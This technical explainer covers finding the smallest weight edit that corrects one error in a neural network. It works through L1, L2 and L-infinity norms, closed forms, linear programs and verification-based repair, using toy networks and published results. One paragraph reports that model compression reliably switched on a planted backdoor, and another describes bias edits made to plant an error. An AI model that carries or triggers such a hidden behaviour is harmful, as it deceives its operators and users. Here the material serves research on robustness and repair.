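# Fixing one error in a trained model with the smallest weight change, compared with fine-tuning and model editing

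## The problem: correcting one answer while changing the model as little as possible

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights, whose values are learned from examples. A trained network may handle nearly every input acceptably and still get a particular one wrong. For example, an image classifier might label a squirrel as a sea lion, or a language model might name the wrong employer for someone. The model's maintainer then wants to correct that answer without changing the others. One approach is to look for the smallest change to the weights that makes the answer right, which researchers have called minimal modification, minimal repair or patching. The main alternatives are fine-tuning, which trains the network further on the error, and model editing, a group of techniques for changing facts in language models.

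### How a network arrives at an answer

A layered network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the weight on its connection, and adds up the products. In most layers it then applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. (Neurons usually add a constant as well, the bias, which the examples below leave out.)

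The last layer applies no ReLU. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, this layer has one neuron per class. Each neuron outputs a score for its class, called a logit, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit.

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. On the input (3, 4), the first hidden neuron computes 1·3 − 2·4 = −5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The second computes 2·3 − 1·4 = 2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The logit of class 1 is then 1·0 − 1·2 = −2, and the logit of class 2 is −1·0 + 1·2 = 2. The network therefore answers class 2, but suppose the correct answer is class 1.

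Training chooses the weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased. Each training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training takes many thousands of these steps. Plain gradient descent doesn't limit how far the weights move in total.

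### The task as an optimisation

Let θ stand for the trained weights and δ for the weight edit, so that the new weights are θ + δ. Let x be the input with the wrong answer, c its correct class, and z_j the logit of class j. For a single input, the problem that Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, set out is:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_c(x;\theta+\delta)\ \ge\ z_j(x;\theta+\delta)+\mu \quad \text{for every class } j \ne c.$$

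The bars denote a norm, which measures the edit's size. The number μ is a small margin that prevents ties, set to 0.1 in Refaeli and Katz's worked example. The condition has to cover every other class, because the correct class could score above the one the model currently predicts but still below a third.

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, define the margin of an input as the logit of its true class minus the largest logit among the other classes. The margin is positive for a correct answer and negative for an error. The deficit is the amount by which the correct class must gain on its top rival, and it equals the required gap μ minus the margin. In the hand-sized network the margin is −2 − 2 = −4, so with a gap of 0.1 the deficit is 4.1. The same form covers several errors at once, with one set of inequalities for each. It also covers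 networks that output quantities instead of classes, and Refaeli and Katz give the example of an output that must be between 3 and 5.

Three norms recur in this literature. Take an edit that changes three weights by 2, −1 and 2.

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes: √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 2.

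An edit that changes only the third weight, by 4, has size 4 under all three norms. It is the smaller of the two edits under L1 but the larger under L2 and L-infinity, so the smallest edit depends on which norm is used.

The size of the smallest change also depends on which weights may change. Refaeli and Katz show this with a five-layer toy network whose two logits are 11 and −11 on an input that belongs to the second class. If only one layer may change, the smallest edit in L1 has size 2.21. It changes a single output weight from 1 to −1.21, and since that weight multiplies an activation of 10, the first logit drops from 11 to −11.1. If two layers may change, an edit of size 2.11 is enough. It changes one early weight from 0.01 to 0 and one output weight from −1 to 1.1. Later weights amplify the early change of 0.01, so it eliminates an activation of 10 one layer further on.

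### Why look for a small change

The obvious way to fix a faulty model is to add the inputs it gets wrong to the training data and train again. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes several obstacles to this. Training can be slow. SqueezeNet, the paper's example, is an image classifier with 727,626 weights, which is tiny by current standards, yet it took days or weeks to train on the hardware of the time. The original data may be private or lost, or a company may have had to delete it under privacy rules. Retraining can also change any weight by any amount, and so introduce errors on inputs that the model used to get right. That risk matters because the model is mostly good. SqueezeNet was right on 93.6% of ordinary test images from nine classes, but on only 18.6% of a collection of photographs chosen because such classifiers commonly fail on them.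 An owner would like to raise the second figure without lowering the first.

Three kinds of methods try to do this without full retraining. Minimal edits solve the optimisation problem above, exactly or approximately. Fine-tuning resumes gradient descent from the trained weights, using only the error or a small set of errors. Model editing changes a chosen fact or behaviour, and in language models it often does this by rewriting a small set of weights that seems to hold the fact.

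The argument for minimal edits assumes that a small change in weights produces a small change in behaviour. Goldberger and colleagues make the cautious claim that a minimal change is "less likely" to alter the network's behaviour on other inputs, and Refaeli and Katz offer the same idea as motivation. Neither statement is a proof, and the assumption deserves some suspicion.

There is mathematics on its side. Evans and Tanner prove that any edit which flips the answer on a correctly classified input must satisfy, in the L2 case,

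$$\text{margin} \ \le\ \sqrt{2}\, L\, \|\delta\|_2,$$

where L, the Lipschitz constant, caps how far the outputs on that input can move per unit of weight change. An input whose margin exceeds the right-hand side keeps its answer. Shrinking the edit shrinks the right-hand side, so more inputs come under the guarantee. The trouble is that L can be large in a deep network, as the toy example with its amplified 0.01 suggests, and inputs with slim margins get no protection at all.

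Evans and Tanner also warn that small changes to a model's weights can have large effects. Engineers routinely compress networks by approximating their weight matrices with simpler ones, assuming that this will barely affect the model's behaviour. In Evans and Tanner's experiments, this kind of compression reliably switched on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker had planted, in models whose accuracy had looked normal before compression.

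Weights can also change greatly without changing the model's answers. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reordering the neurons of a hidden layer along with their connections, which leaves the function exactly the same. The paper also points out that a correction specifies the model's behaviour only on the inputs it names. Many models, possibly infinitely many, satisfy the correction, and they can differ on all other inputs. In a minimal edit, the norm and the decision about which weights may move determine which of these models results. Experiments are needed to test whether this selects a good model.

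### Measuring what an edit does

Such experiments rely on four measures, which Sotoudeh and Thakur define for image and control networks. Researchers who edit language models use similar measures, some under different names.

Efficacy, often called reliability in work on language models, is the share of targeted errors that the edit corrects. For a single error, it is either 0% or 100%.

Generalisation is whether the correction carries over to similar inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur measure it as the gain in accuracy on a separate set of inputs with the same kind of fault, such as other images of handwritten digits obscured by fog. For a language model, the similar inputs are usually paraphrases of the edited question. Ye and colleagues also want the model to answer questions that require several steps of reasoning from the new fact. A method that does well on paraphrases can still do badly on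 these questions.

Locality, also commonly called specificity, is whether answers to unrelated inputs stay the same after an edit. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives the usual definition for language models, which counts an edit as local if the model still gives its earlier output on unrelated entries.

Drawdown is the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on inputs the edit was not meant to affect. A model whose accuracy on those inputs falls from 96% to 93% has a drawdown of three points.

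An edit can have zero drawdown and still have poor locality. If a model gets 90 of 100 unrelated inputs right, and an edit breaks five of those answers but repairs five others, drawdown is zero even though ten answers have changed. The difference is large in practice for language models. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 2,000 of the standard locality questions from a widely used dataset. Its answers agreed with the dataset's official ones in only about 33% of cases. Scoring the edited model against official answers therefore does little to show whether the edit disturbed the other two thirds. Liu and colleagues propose instead comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, which needs no official answer.

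The measures also conflict, because an edit that reaches every paraphrase of a question tends to reach some neighbouring questions too. In the tests reported in *KLOD* (August 2026), the KLOD editing method had the highest locality of the editing methods compared, but generalised less well as a result. Even then, its locality score on one standard dataset was only 44.75 out of 100 after 3,000 edits to a Llama 3 model.

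### Where the idea comes from

People have tried to correct errors while disturbing little else for about as long as trainable networks have existed. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, call this the minimal disturbance principle and trace it to the LMS rule of 1960, which adjusts a single linear unit. The rule moves the weights in the direction of the input vector because that direction achieves a given correction with the smallest L2 change. Widrow and Lehr conclude that responses to earlier inputs are minimally disturbed "on the average", but the response to a particular input can still change substantially. An edit δ shifts the unit's output on another input x′ by δ·x′, which is zero when the two vectors are perpendicular and can be large when they point the same way.

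Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, turned the idea into an explicit optimisation for linear classifiers that learn from one example at a time. Take a classifier with weights w that assigns an input x to one of two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of w·x. If y(w·x) is at least 1, the example is right with room to spare and the rule does nothing, which is the passive part. Otherwise it finds the closest weights, in L2, that satisfy the condition. The solution has a closed form:

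$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{\ell}{\|x\|_2^2}\, y\, x, \qquad \ell = 1 - y\,(w\cdot x).$$

With more than two classes, each class has its own weight vector. The rule adds τx to the correct class's vector and subtracts τx from that of the highest-scoring wrong class. Here τ = ℓ / (2‖x‖²), and ℓ is the amount by which the correct class's score falls short of beating the wrong class's score by 1.

The output layer of the hand-sized network is a linear classifier whose input is the pair of hidden activations, (0, 2), so the rule applies to it directly. With a required gap of 1, the deficit is 5. The squared length of (0, 2) is 4, so τ is 5/8. The rule therefore raises one weight by 1.25 and lowers another by 1.25. The logit for class 1 rises from −2 to 0.5 and the other logit falls from 2 to −0.5, which puts class 1 ahead by exactly the required gap.

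With three or more classes, this multiclass rule can leave the answer wrong because it adjusts the correct class against only the top rival. If the correct class scores 0 and two rivals score 10 and 9, the update brings the correct class to 5.5 and the first rival to 4.5, so the class at 9 now wins. Crammer and colleagues knew that enforcing the full set of inequalities requires a more demanding computation, and accepted the shortcut for its closed form. They also warned that because the rule changes the weights as much as needed to fit the latest example, a single mislabelled one can move them far in the wrong direction and cause several later mistakes. Their remedy was a variant that caps the size of τ, which sometimes leaves the example uncorrected. Anyone correcting a deployed model faces the same choice between a full and a capped update whenever the "right" answer is in doubt.

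The closed form is generally unavailable in a deep network, because edited weights in different layers multiply one another and pass through ReLUs on the way to the logits. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) describes patching a deep network by changing its weights so that its outputs meet a specification. The stated aim is to keep the changes small, but they aren't guaranteed to be the smallest possible. In 2020, Goldberger and colleagues, including Joseph Keshet, a co-author of the passive-aggressive paper, sought that guarantee. They defined the minimal modification problem for deep networks and tackled it with verification software, which proves or refutes statements about a network. To keep the computation manageable, they let only one layer change at a time, and the output layer was the easiest case.

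## Choosing the norm and computing the edit in the output layer

The output layer is the easiest to edit because no other layer follows it. Editing its weights doesn't change the activations entering it. If a weight rises by 0.5 and its activation is 10, the logit rises by 5, and no later ReLU or weight alters that increase. When only two classes compete, the smallest edit can be calculated by hand under all three norms.

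### The smallest edit for two classes

Let z be the list of activations that the last hidden layer outputs for the input with the wrong answer. Let δ_c be the changes to the weights of the correct class, and δ_r the changes to the weights of its rival. The edit moves the two logits by δ_c·z and δ_r·z, so it closes the deficit d when

$$(\delta_c-\delta_r)\cdot z\ \ge\ d.$$

Raising the correct class's weight on activation z_i by one unit closes the gap by z_i, and so does lowering the rival's weight on z_i by one unit. If z_i is negative, which cannot happen after a ReLU, each weight has to move in the opposite direction to close the gap. The norm determines how to divide the change among the weights.

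A unit of change to any weight adds the same amount to the L1 norm, so the smallest edit by that norm changes only one weight attached to the largest activation, where the change has the most effect.

Under L-infinity, once one weight has moved by M, all the others can move by up to M without increasing the norm. The smallest edit therefore raises every weight of the correct class by M and lowers every weight of the rival class by M, except that weights on zero activations can stay unchanged because they don't affect the gap. This reduces the gap by 2M times the sum of the activations.

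Crammer and colleagues derive their update with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to minimise one quantity while holding another fixed, and the same method gives the smallest L2 edit. We minimise half the squared L2 size of the edit, minus λ times the amount by which the edit closes the gap. Setting the derivatives to zero gives δ_c = λz and δ_r = −λz, so each weight changes in proportion to its activation. The gap then closes by 2λ‖z‖₂², which must equal d, so λ = d/(2‖z‖₂²), the same step size as in the multiclass passive-aggressive rule. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026), which is mainly about noise in training, contains a short proof of the same pattern for a whole layer. When a layer's outputs on one input must change by given amounts, the smallest L2 edit changes each neuron's weights in proportion to the incoming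 activations.

The three minimal sizes are:

$$\text{L1: } \frac{d}{\max_i |z_i|}\qquad\quad \text{L2: } \frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\|z\|_2}\qquad\quad \text{L-infinity: } \frac{d}{2\,\|z\|_1}$$

No smaller edit works, by Hölder's inequality, which caps the dot product of two vectors by the product of their sizes in suitably paired norms. The general bound that Evans and Tanner prove for deep networks gives the same constants. The factor of √2 in its L2 form becomes 1 for L1 and 2 for L-infinity, and the Lipschitz constant in the output layer is the largest entry of z for L1, its L2 norm for L2 and its sum for L-infinity. Their bound uses the margin where the calculation here uses the deficit, but the arithmetic is the same. An edit in the output layer can meet the bound exactly.

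In all three formulas, the size of the edit is proportional to the deficit, so an error made by a wide margin needs a larger edit. The deficit includes the required safety gap. Goldberger and colleagues omit this gap when they solve the output-layer problem for their small example network, whose logits start at −2 and 2. Their L-infinity solution raises one weight by 1 and lowers another by 1, which brings both logits to exactly 0. A minimal edit only just meets its condition, so without a gap it produces a tie.

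### A worked example, and what happens to another input

In the five-layer toy network of Refaeli and Katz, the two neurons in the last hidden layer have activations of 10 and 1 on an input that belongs to the second class. The output weights are 1 and 1 for the first class and −1 and −1 for the second, so the logits are 11 and −11. With a safety gap of 0.1, the deficit is 22.1.

The size of the L1 edit is 22.1 divided by the largest activation, 10, which gives the 2.21 that Refaeli and Katz report. They change the first class's weight on the stronger neuron, but raising the second class's weight on that neuron from −1 to 1.21 would have been a change of the same size.

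The L2 edit has size 22.1/(√2 × √101), or about 1.55. It moves the two weights on the stronger neuron by about 1.09 each and the two on the weaker neuron by about 0.11 each. The L-infinity edit has size 22.1/(2 × 11), or about 1.00, and moves all four weights by that amount.

Suppose a second input produces the activations 1 and 10, the reverse of the first. Its logits are also 11 and −11, but this time the first class is the right answer, so its margin is 22. Each edit reduces this margin. The L1 edit changes a weight on the first neuron, whose activation is now 1, so the margin falls by 2.21 × 1 = 2.21. With the L2 edit it falls by about 4.38. With the L-infinity edit it falls by 22.1, which is just enough to make the model misclassify this input.

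| | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | one, on the largest activation | all with a non-zero activation, in proportion to it | all with a non-zero activation, by the same amount |
| Size of the edit in the toy network | 2.21 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| Shift in the logit gap on the second input | 2.21 | 4.38 | 22.1 |
| Second input's margin afterwards (22 before) | 19.79 | 17.62 | −0.1 |

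The L-infinity edit is worse than the table suggests. It has the smallest number in the second row, but it erases what the layer had learned. The four output weights were 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the edit leaves all of them within 0.005 of zero, with the second class's weight slightly larger on both neurons. The edited network therefore predicts the second class for every input that activates either neuron.

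The same calculation works for any output layer. Let z′ be the activations on some other input, and let k be the neuron with the largest activation on the corrected one. The gap between the two competing classes shifts by

$$\text{L1: } d\,\frac{z'_k}{z_k}\qquad\quad \text{L2: } d\,\frac{z\cdot z'}{\|z\|_2^2}\qquad\quad \text{L-infinity: } d\,\frac{\sum_{i:\,z_i>0} z'_i}{\sum_i z_i}$$

Each fraction measures how much the two inputs' activations overlap, but the kind of overlap depends on the norm. The L1 fraction depends on only one neuron, and the L2 fraction depends on the similarity between the two whole activation patterns. The L-infinity fraction hardly depends on the pattern, because every neuron that is active on both inputs adds to the total with equal weight. If an unrelated input activates the same neurons to about the same total, its gap shifts by about the full d, however differently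 the activity is spread among them, as happened with the second input above.

The L1 edit can disturb other inputs more than the L2 or L-infinity edit does. Suppose the misclassified input gives one neuron an activation of 2 and 98 others an activation of 1, while another input gives that first neuron an activation of 4 and the rest 0. The L1 edit shifts the second input's gap by 2d, twice as far as it shifts the misclassified input's gap. The L2 edit shifts the second input's gap by about 0.08d, and the L-infinity edit shifts it by 0.04d. The L1 edit relies on a single neuron, so its effect on other inputs depends on how often they activate that neuron and how strongly.

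### More than two classes

With more than two classes, each rival j has its own deficit d_j and its own inequality:

$$(\delta_c-\delta_j)\cdot z\ \ge\ d_j \quad\text{for every } j\ne c.$$

All of these constraints are linear in the weight changes. Under L1 or L-infinity, the quantity to minimise can also be written in linear form, so the problem is a linear program. Under L2, that quantity is a sum of squares, so the problem is a quadratic program. Standard solvers find the exact optimum in both cases.

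For a single input, the minimal edit size under L1 or L-infinity is the same with many classes as with two. Under L1, changing one weight is still enough. Raising the correct class's weight on the largest activation until that class beats the top rival also makes it beat the others, because it trails them by less. Under L-infinity, the correct class's weights rise by M, and the weights of any rival it still hasn't beaten can fall by up to M without increasing the edit's L-infinity norm.

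Only the L2 edit gets larger. Matsushima, Shimizu and colleagues (2010), in *Exact Passive-Aggressive Algorithm for Multiclass Classification Using Support Class*, found a closed form for this case, which repairs the shortcut in the original passive-aggressive rule. Their update lowers several rivals at once, and they call the rivals that take part the support classes. In terms of deficits, the solution raises the correct logit by

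$$t=\frac{\sum_{j\in S} d_j}{|S|+1}$$

and lowers each support class j by d_j − t. The set S contains exactly the rivals whose deficits are larger than t, so one can build it by adding rivals in order of deficit until the next one no longer qualifies.

In the earlier example, the correct class has a logit of 0 and its two rivals have logits of 10 and 9. A required gap of 1 makes the deficits 11 and 10, so t = 21/3 = 7. The correct logit rises to 7 and both rivals fall to 6. *Exact Passive-Aggressive Algorithms for Multiclass Classification Using Bandit Feedbacks* also finds which constraints are active, but in a harder setting where the learner receives feedback only that its answer was wrong and has to guess the correct class.

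A solver can also minimise other objectives. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, 2021) argue that a minimal weight change does not guarantee that the network keeps its accuracy. They minimise the squared error on a sample of training data plus the largest weight change, subject to the required corrections. In the last layer this is still a quadratic program. Unlike the pure minimal edit, this method requires the maintainer to have suitable data.

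### Writing the L1 problem as a linear program

Goldberger and colleagues state that the output-layer problem is a linear program under L-infinity but not under L1, because the L1 norm contains absolute values. For L1 they used a verification engine that supports absolute values, but it became so slow that they tested far fewer simultaneous changes than under L-infinity.

The obstacle isn't real. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that auxiliary variables let a linear program minimise either norm. For each weight change δ_i, add a new variable t_i and two constraints:

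$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge\delta_i,\quad t_i\ge-\delta_i,\quad\text{and the correction constraints.}$$

The two constraints force t_i to be at least |δ_i|. Minimising the sum makes each t_i equal to |δ_i|, so the minimum sum is exactly the L1 norm. This encoding would fail if the norm were being maximised, because t_i would have no upper bound. L-infinity needs only one extra variable M, with M ≥ δ_i and M ≥ −δ_i for every weight. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) had already given both encodings for a related problem, finding the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it.

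For the toy network, the linear program has four weight changes, four auxiliary variables and a single correction constraint:

$$10\,\delta_{2,1}+\delta_{2,2}-10\,\delta_{1,1}-\delta_{1,2}\ \ge\ 22.1,$$

where the first index is the class and the second the neuron. The minimum is 2.21, as before. Nobody needs a solver for this, but a solver becomes necessary once several corrections have to share the same weights.

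The smallest edit is unique under L2 but often not under L1 or L-infinity. Under L1, raising the correct class's weight and lowering the rival's weight can give edits of the same size, as in the toy network. L-infinity leaves much more freedom, because the weights on silent neurons can change by any amount between −M and M, and so can most of the weights of classes that play no part in the error, as long as none of those classes overtakes the correct one. A solver returns whichever minimal edit it happens to reach, though these edits can have quite different effects on other inputs. A second optimisation can break the tie, for instance by choosing the edit with the smallest L2 norm among those with the minimum L-infinity size.

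### Editing only the biases

Most networks add a bias to each logit, and changing the biases alone can also correct an answer. The maintainer raises the correct class's bias and lowers the rival's until the two changes add up to d. The smallest such change has size d under L1, d/√2 under L2 and d/2 under L-infinity.

A bias behaves like a weight on a neuron whose activation is always 1. Every input therefore overlaps completely with the corrected one on that neuron, so a bias edit shifts the gap between the two classes by the full d on every input, which would be 22.1 in the toy network. The edit is easy to compute and changes only two numbers, but it has no locality for those two classes. An input keeps its answer only if its margin is large enough to absorb the shift.

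If a linear program can change both weights and biases, and no activation exceeds 1 on the misclassified input, the smallest L1 edit changes only the biases, even if the user never intended to edit them. A bias acts as a weight on a constant activation of 1, which in this case is the largest available. Excluding the biases from the edit avoids this.

Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Incorrect by Construction*, provide some indirect evidence on bias edits, though they wanted to plant an error rather than remove one. They took a small network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and searched for changes to the biases in all layers, each no larger than 0.25, that would make it read one image of a 1 as a 7. The edited network also had to classify ten other images correctly, one of each digit. On average over two such edits, overall accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%. Accuracy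 on 1s fell from 97.6% to 73.9%, while accuracy on 7s rose from 91.6% to 95.0%. Requiring correct answers on the ten images did little to protect other images of the same digits. These weren't minimal edits, and hidden-layer biases don't shift every input equally, but the damage was concentrated on the class that the edit pushed down, as the formula predicts.

### The norms compared on a digit network

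Goldberger and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of L1 and L-infinity in an output layer. Their MNIST network had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 150 neurons and ten outputs, so the output layer had 1,500 weights. They had trained it to assign unexpected labels of their choosing to 100 secret inputs, called watermarks, which a vendor can use to prove ownership of a network. For each watermark separately, they computed the smallest output-layer edit that changed its predicted label, then measured accuracy on ordinary digits.

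| Norm | Mean size of edit (range) | Mean accuracy afterwards (range) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0.97 |
| L-infinity | 0.34 (0.30 to 0.38) | 0.87 (0.86 to 0.88) |
| L1 | 27.95 (21.56 to 35.91) | 0.94 (0.56 to 0.97) |

The L-infinity edits lowered accuracy by about ten points every time. The L1 edits lowered it by three points on average. Some of them barely lowered it, but the worst lowered it by 41 points.

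The overlap formulas explain both patterns. In the one case that Goldberger and colleagues illustrate, the L1 edit changed one of the 1,500 weights by about 35, while the L-infinity edit changed almost all of them by at most 0.32. The closed forms give the ratio of those sizes as twice the sum of the activations divided by the largest activation. The activations on that watermark must therefore have added up to about 55 times the largest, so at least 55 or so of the 150 neurons were active. An L-infinity edit spread over that many neurons shifts the network's outputs on nearly every digit image by similar amounts. An L1 edit on one neuron affects only the images that activate that neuron, which could be very few or a large part of the test set.

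In the worst L1 result, the edit must have raised a weight of the new label, which then drew in images of many other digits. Lowering a weight of the old label can change the answer only on images that the network used to give that label. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the MNIST images, so that kind of edit couldn't cause a loss of 41 points. When the correct class has only one rival to beat, raising its weight and lowering the rival's have the same L1 size. Lowering the rival's weight then looks safer, because the damage is limited to one class. If there are more rivals, the maintainer can raise the correct class just enough to beat the second-placed rival and lower the top rival by the rest, and the L1 size is still minimal.

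The L-infinity norm may not be the only cause of the ten-point drop. Changing the label required moving only the weights of two classes, at most 300 of the 1,500. If nearly all 1,500 moved, the solver had picked one of many tied solutions, and a tie-breaking rule might have found a less damaging one.

They also found that, for all 100 watermarks, the new label was the class that originally had the second-highest logit. This follows from the formulas: under these norms, the size of the edit is proportional to the deficit, and the runner-up always has the smallest deficit, so switching to it takes the smallest edit. Any new label would do in this test, whereas a maintainer correcting a real error has to reach one particular class, which may have started in fifth place.

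Refaeli and Katz tested actual errors a year later, on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 20 neurons each. In each of 2,000 trials, they corrected a single input with an L-infinity edit to the final layer. The mean edit size was 0.031, about a tenth of that in the watermark test, and mean accuracy afterwards was 0.94, but the worst edit lowered accuracy to 0.585. So the narrow range that Goldberger and colleagues found for L-infinity doesn't always hold for other networks and errors. One likely reason is that the deficits varied more. Refaeli and Katz's edits ranged in size from 0.0029 to 0.1875, a factor of about 65, and the shift on every other input grows in proportion to the deficit.

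Both tests used small digit classifiers in 2020 and 2021, and neither included L2, so they don't show which norm is best. Edit sizes can't be used to choose a norm, because an L-infinity size of 0.34 and an L1 size of 27.95 are in different units. In the watermark test, the edit with the larger number had the better average accuracy. If average loss is what matters, L1 has the better record, provided that someone checks each edit before using it. Without that check, the L1 edit is the riskier choice in the watermark test.

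The check takes little computation in the output layer. The maintainer runs a sample of ordinary inputs through the network once and stores their last-layer activations. Computing the effect of a candidate edit on any of those inputs then takes only a few multiplications. The maintainer can therefore compute the edits for all three norms, along with several one-weight edits on different neurons, and keep the one that changes the fewest answers. This may well be an edit that no norm would have selected, such as a change of 3 on a neuron that rarely fires elsewhere instead of a change of 2.21 on one that fires all the time. The maintainer can also use the stored activations to define the norm, so that it penalizes changes along commonly used directions more heavily. Several methods for editing facts in language models use this approach.

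## Editing a hidden layer with exact solvers

An edit to a hidden layer passes through that layer's ReLUs, and often through several more layers, before it affects the logits. For a given input, each neuron in the layer is either on, with a positive activation, or off, with an activation of zero. Changing one of a neuron's incoming weights can alter the value it passes on and can also switch the neuron on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this coupling. It breaks the proportionality between weight change and logit change that made the output layer easy to edit.

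The hand-sized network from the first section shows the difficulty. On the input (3, 4), its two hidden neurons have sums of −5 and 2, so the first is off and the second outputs 2. Suppose that only the four weights entering these neurons may change. Let w₁ and w₃ be the changes to the first neuron's weights, and w₂ and w₄ the changes to the second neuron's. The correct class then leads its rival by

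$$2\,\text{ReLU}(3w_1+4w_3-5)\;-\;2\,\text{ReLU}(3w_2+4w_4+2).$$

With no edit, this lead is −4. The smallest L1 edit that raises it to zero lowers one weight of the second neuron by 0.5, which switches that neuron off and leaves both logits at 0. A positive lead requires the first neuron to switch on, because the second term is never above zero. The first neuron's sum starts at −5, and changes too small to bring it above zero have no effect. Requiring a lead of 0.1 therefore increases the smallest L1 edit from 0.5 to about 1.76. In the output layer of the same network, the same requirement increases it only from 2 to 2.05.

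A solver can still find the exact smallest edit by going through the activation patterns, which list which neurons are on and which are off, one at a time. Within a pattern no neuron switches, so the constraint is linear again and a linear program can find the smallest edit for that pattern. The small example network has four patterns. Two of them allow no positive lead, and each of the other two needs an edit of about 1.76. But a layer of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, and every further layer multiplies that number.

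Cleverer searches can skip many patterns, but no known method avoids the growth in every case. Sotoudeh and Thakur state that the problem is NP-hard even when only one layer may change. This is because changing a neuron's incoming weights can shift its sum up or down independently of the other neurons' sums, so choosing an edit is much like choosing an input for the rest of the network. Deciding whether some input in a given range produces a given output is the standard problem in neural network verification, and it is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

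### Treating the edit as an input

Goldberger and colleagues used this similarity to solve the problem. Verification software takes a fixed network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It either finds an input in the range that meets the condition or proves that there is none. Engineers normally use it to look for inputs that make a network fail. Goldberger and colleagues instead held the misclassified input fixed and searched over weight changes:

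1. Run the misclassified input through the layers before the edited one and store the activations, which the edit cannot affect.
2. Build a new network whose inputs are the weight changes. Its first layer computes the edited layer's sums, which in the hand-sized network are 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5 and 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2. The layers after that are copies of the original ones.
3. Use the verification software to find out whether any set of weight changes between −M and M makes the correct class win.
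4. If there is one, try a smaller M. If there is none, try a larger one. Each step halves the remaining range.

In the hand-sized network with a gap of 0.1, the smallest L-infinity edit has size 5.05/7, or about 0.72. A binary search between 0 and 1 would find no solution at 0.5, then find one at 0.75. Ten such steps narrow the answer to within 0.001.

This method gives the strongest guarantee in this section. Up to the tolerance of the search, no smaller change to that layer corrects the answer in the ordinary network. A smaller edit may still exist in another layer or spread over several. Each additional input to correct adds another copy of the network to the query, and all copies share the same weight changes. The running time can grow exponentially with the total size of the query.

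Goldberger and colleagues also tried to repair a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One proposed version uses 45 small networks, each of which takes five numbers describing the aircraft and an intruder and outputs one of five turning advisories. Earlier verification work had found that one network broke a safety property requiring it to advise a weak turn or no turn in certain situations.

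The property covers infinitely many inputs, so correcting the one known violation would not have been enough. Instead, a loop computed the smallest edit to the original network that corrected every violation found so far, then ran the verification software on the edited network. If the software found a new violation, the loop added it to the list and started again. An edit that passes the check is the smallest one that satisfies the whole property, because any other edit that does so must also correct the listed violations, so it cannot be smaller.

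Goldberger and colleagues stopped the loop after several days, while the software was still checking the third modification. The first two modifications each changed one weight and the third changed two, all by about 0.003 or less. These edits were confined to the last layer, and the run stalled on checking the property rather than on finding an edit. The violations were far apart, which the researchers suggest may explain why the fault was hard to remove.

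### Separating the on-off pattern from the values

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoided the search by using a decoupled network, which has two copies of the weights. The activation copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The value copy computes the output without ReLUs of its own. Each of its neurons passes on its sum if its counterpart in the activation copy is on, and outputs zero otherwise. Before any edit, the two copies are identical, so the decoupled network gives the same outputs as the original.

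The repair changes only one layer of the value copy, so the activation pattern for each input stays the same, and the change in output is a linear function of the weight changes. We get all the coefficients by computing the derivatives of the output with respect to that layer's weights once for each input. The repair is then a linear program that minimises the L1 or L-infinity norm of the weight changes. This also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, because the value copy replaces the curve with its tangent line at the point that the activation copy computes.

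Their worked example is a network with one input x and one output. Two hidden neurons matter in it. The first, A, outputs x when x is positive, and the output layer subtracts this value. The second, B, outputs x − 1 when x is above 1, and the output layer adds it. The output is therefore −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair should bring the first output to between −1 and −0.8, and the second to between −0.2 and 0. Let a and b be the changes to the weights on x in neurons A and B, and let β be the change to B's bias. In the decoupled network, the outputs become

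$$N'(0.5)=-0.5-0.5\,a,\qquad N'(1.5)=-1-1.5\,a+1.5\,b+\beta.$$

To meet the first requirement, a must be at least 0.6. Setting a to 0.6 lowers the second output to −1.9, so b and β must raise it by 1.7 to reach −0.2. A unit of b adds 1.5 and a unit of β adds 1, so the smallest L1 edit uses b alone, with b = 1.7/1.5, or about 1.13. The total L1 size of the edit is about 1.73.

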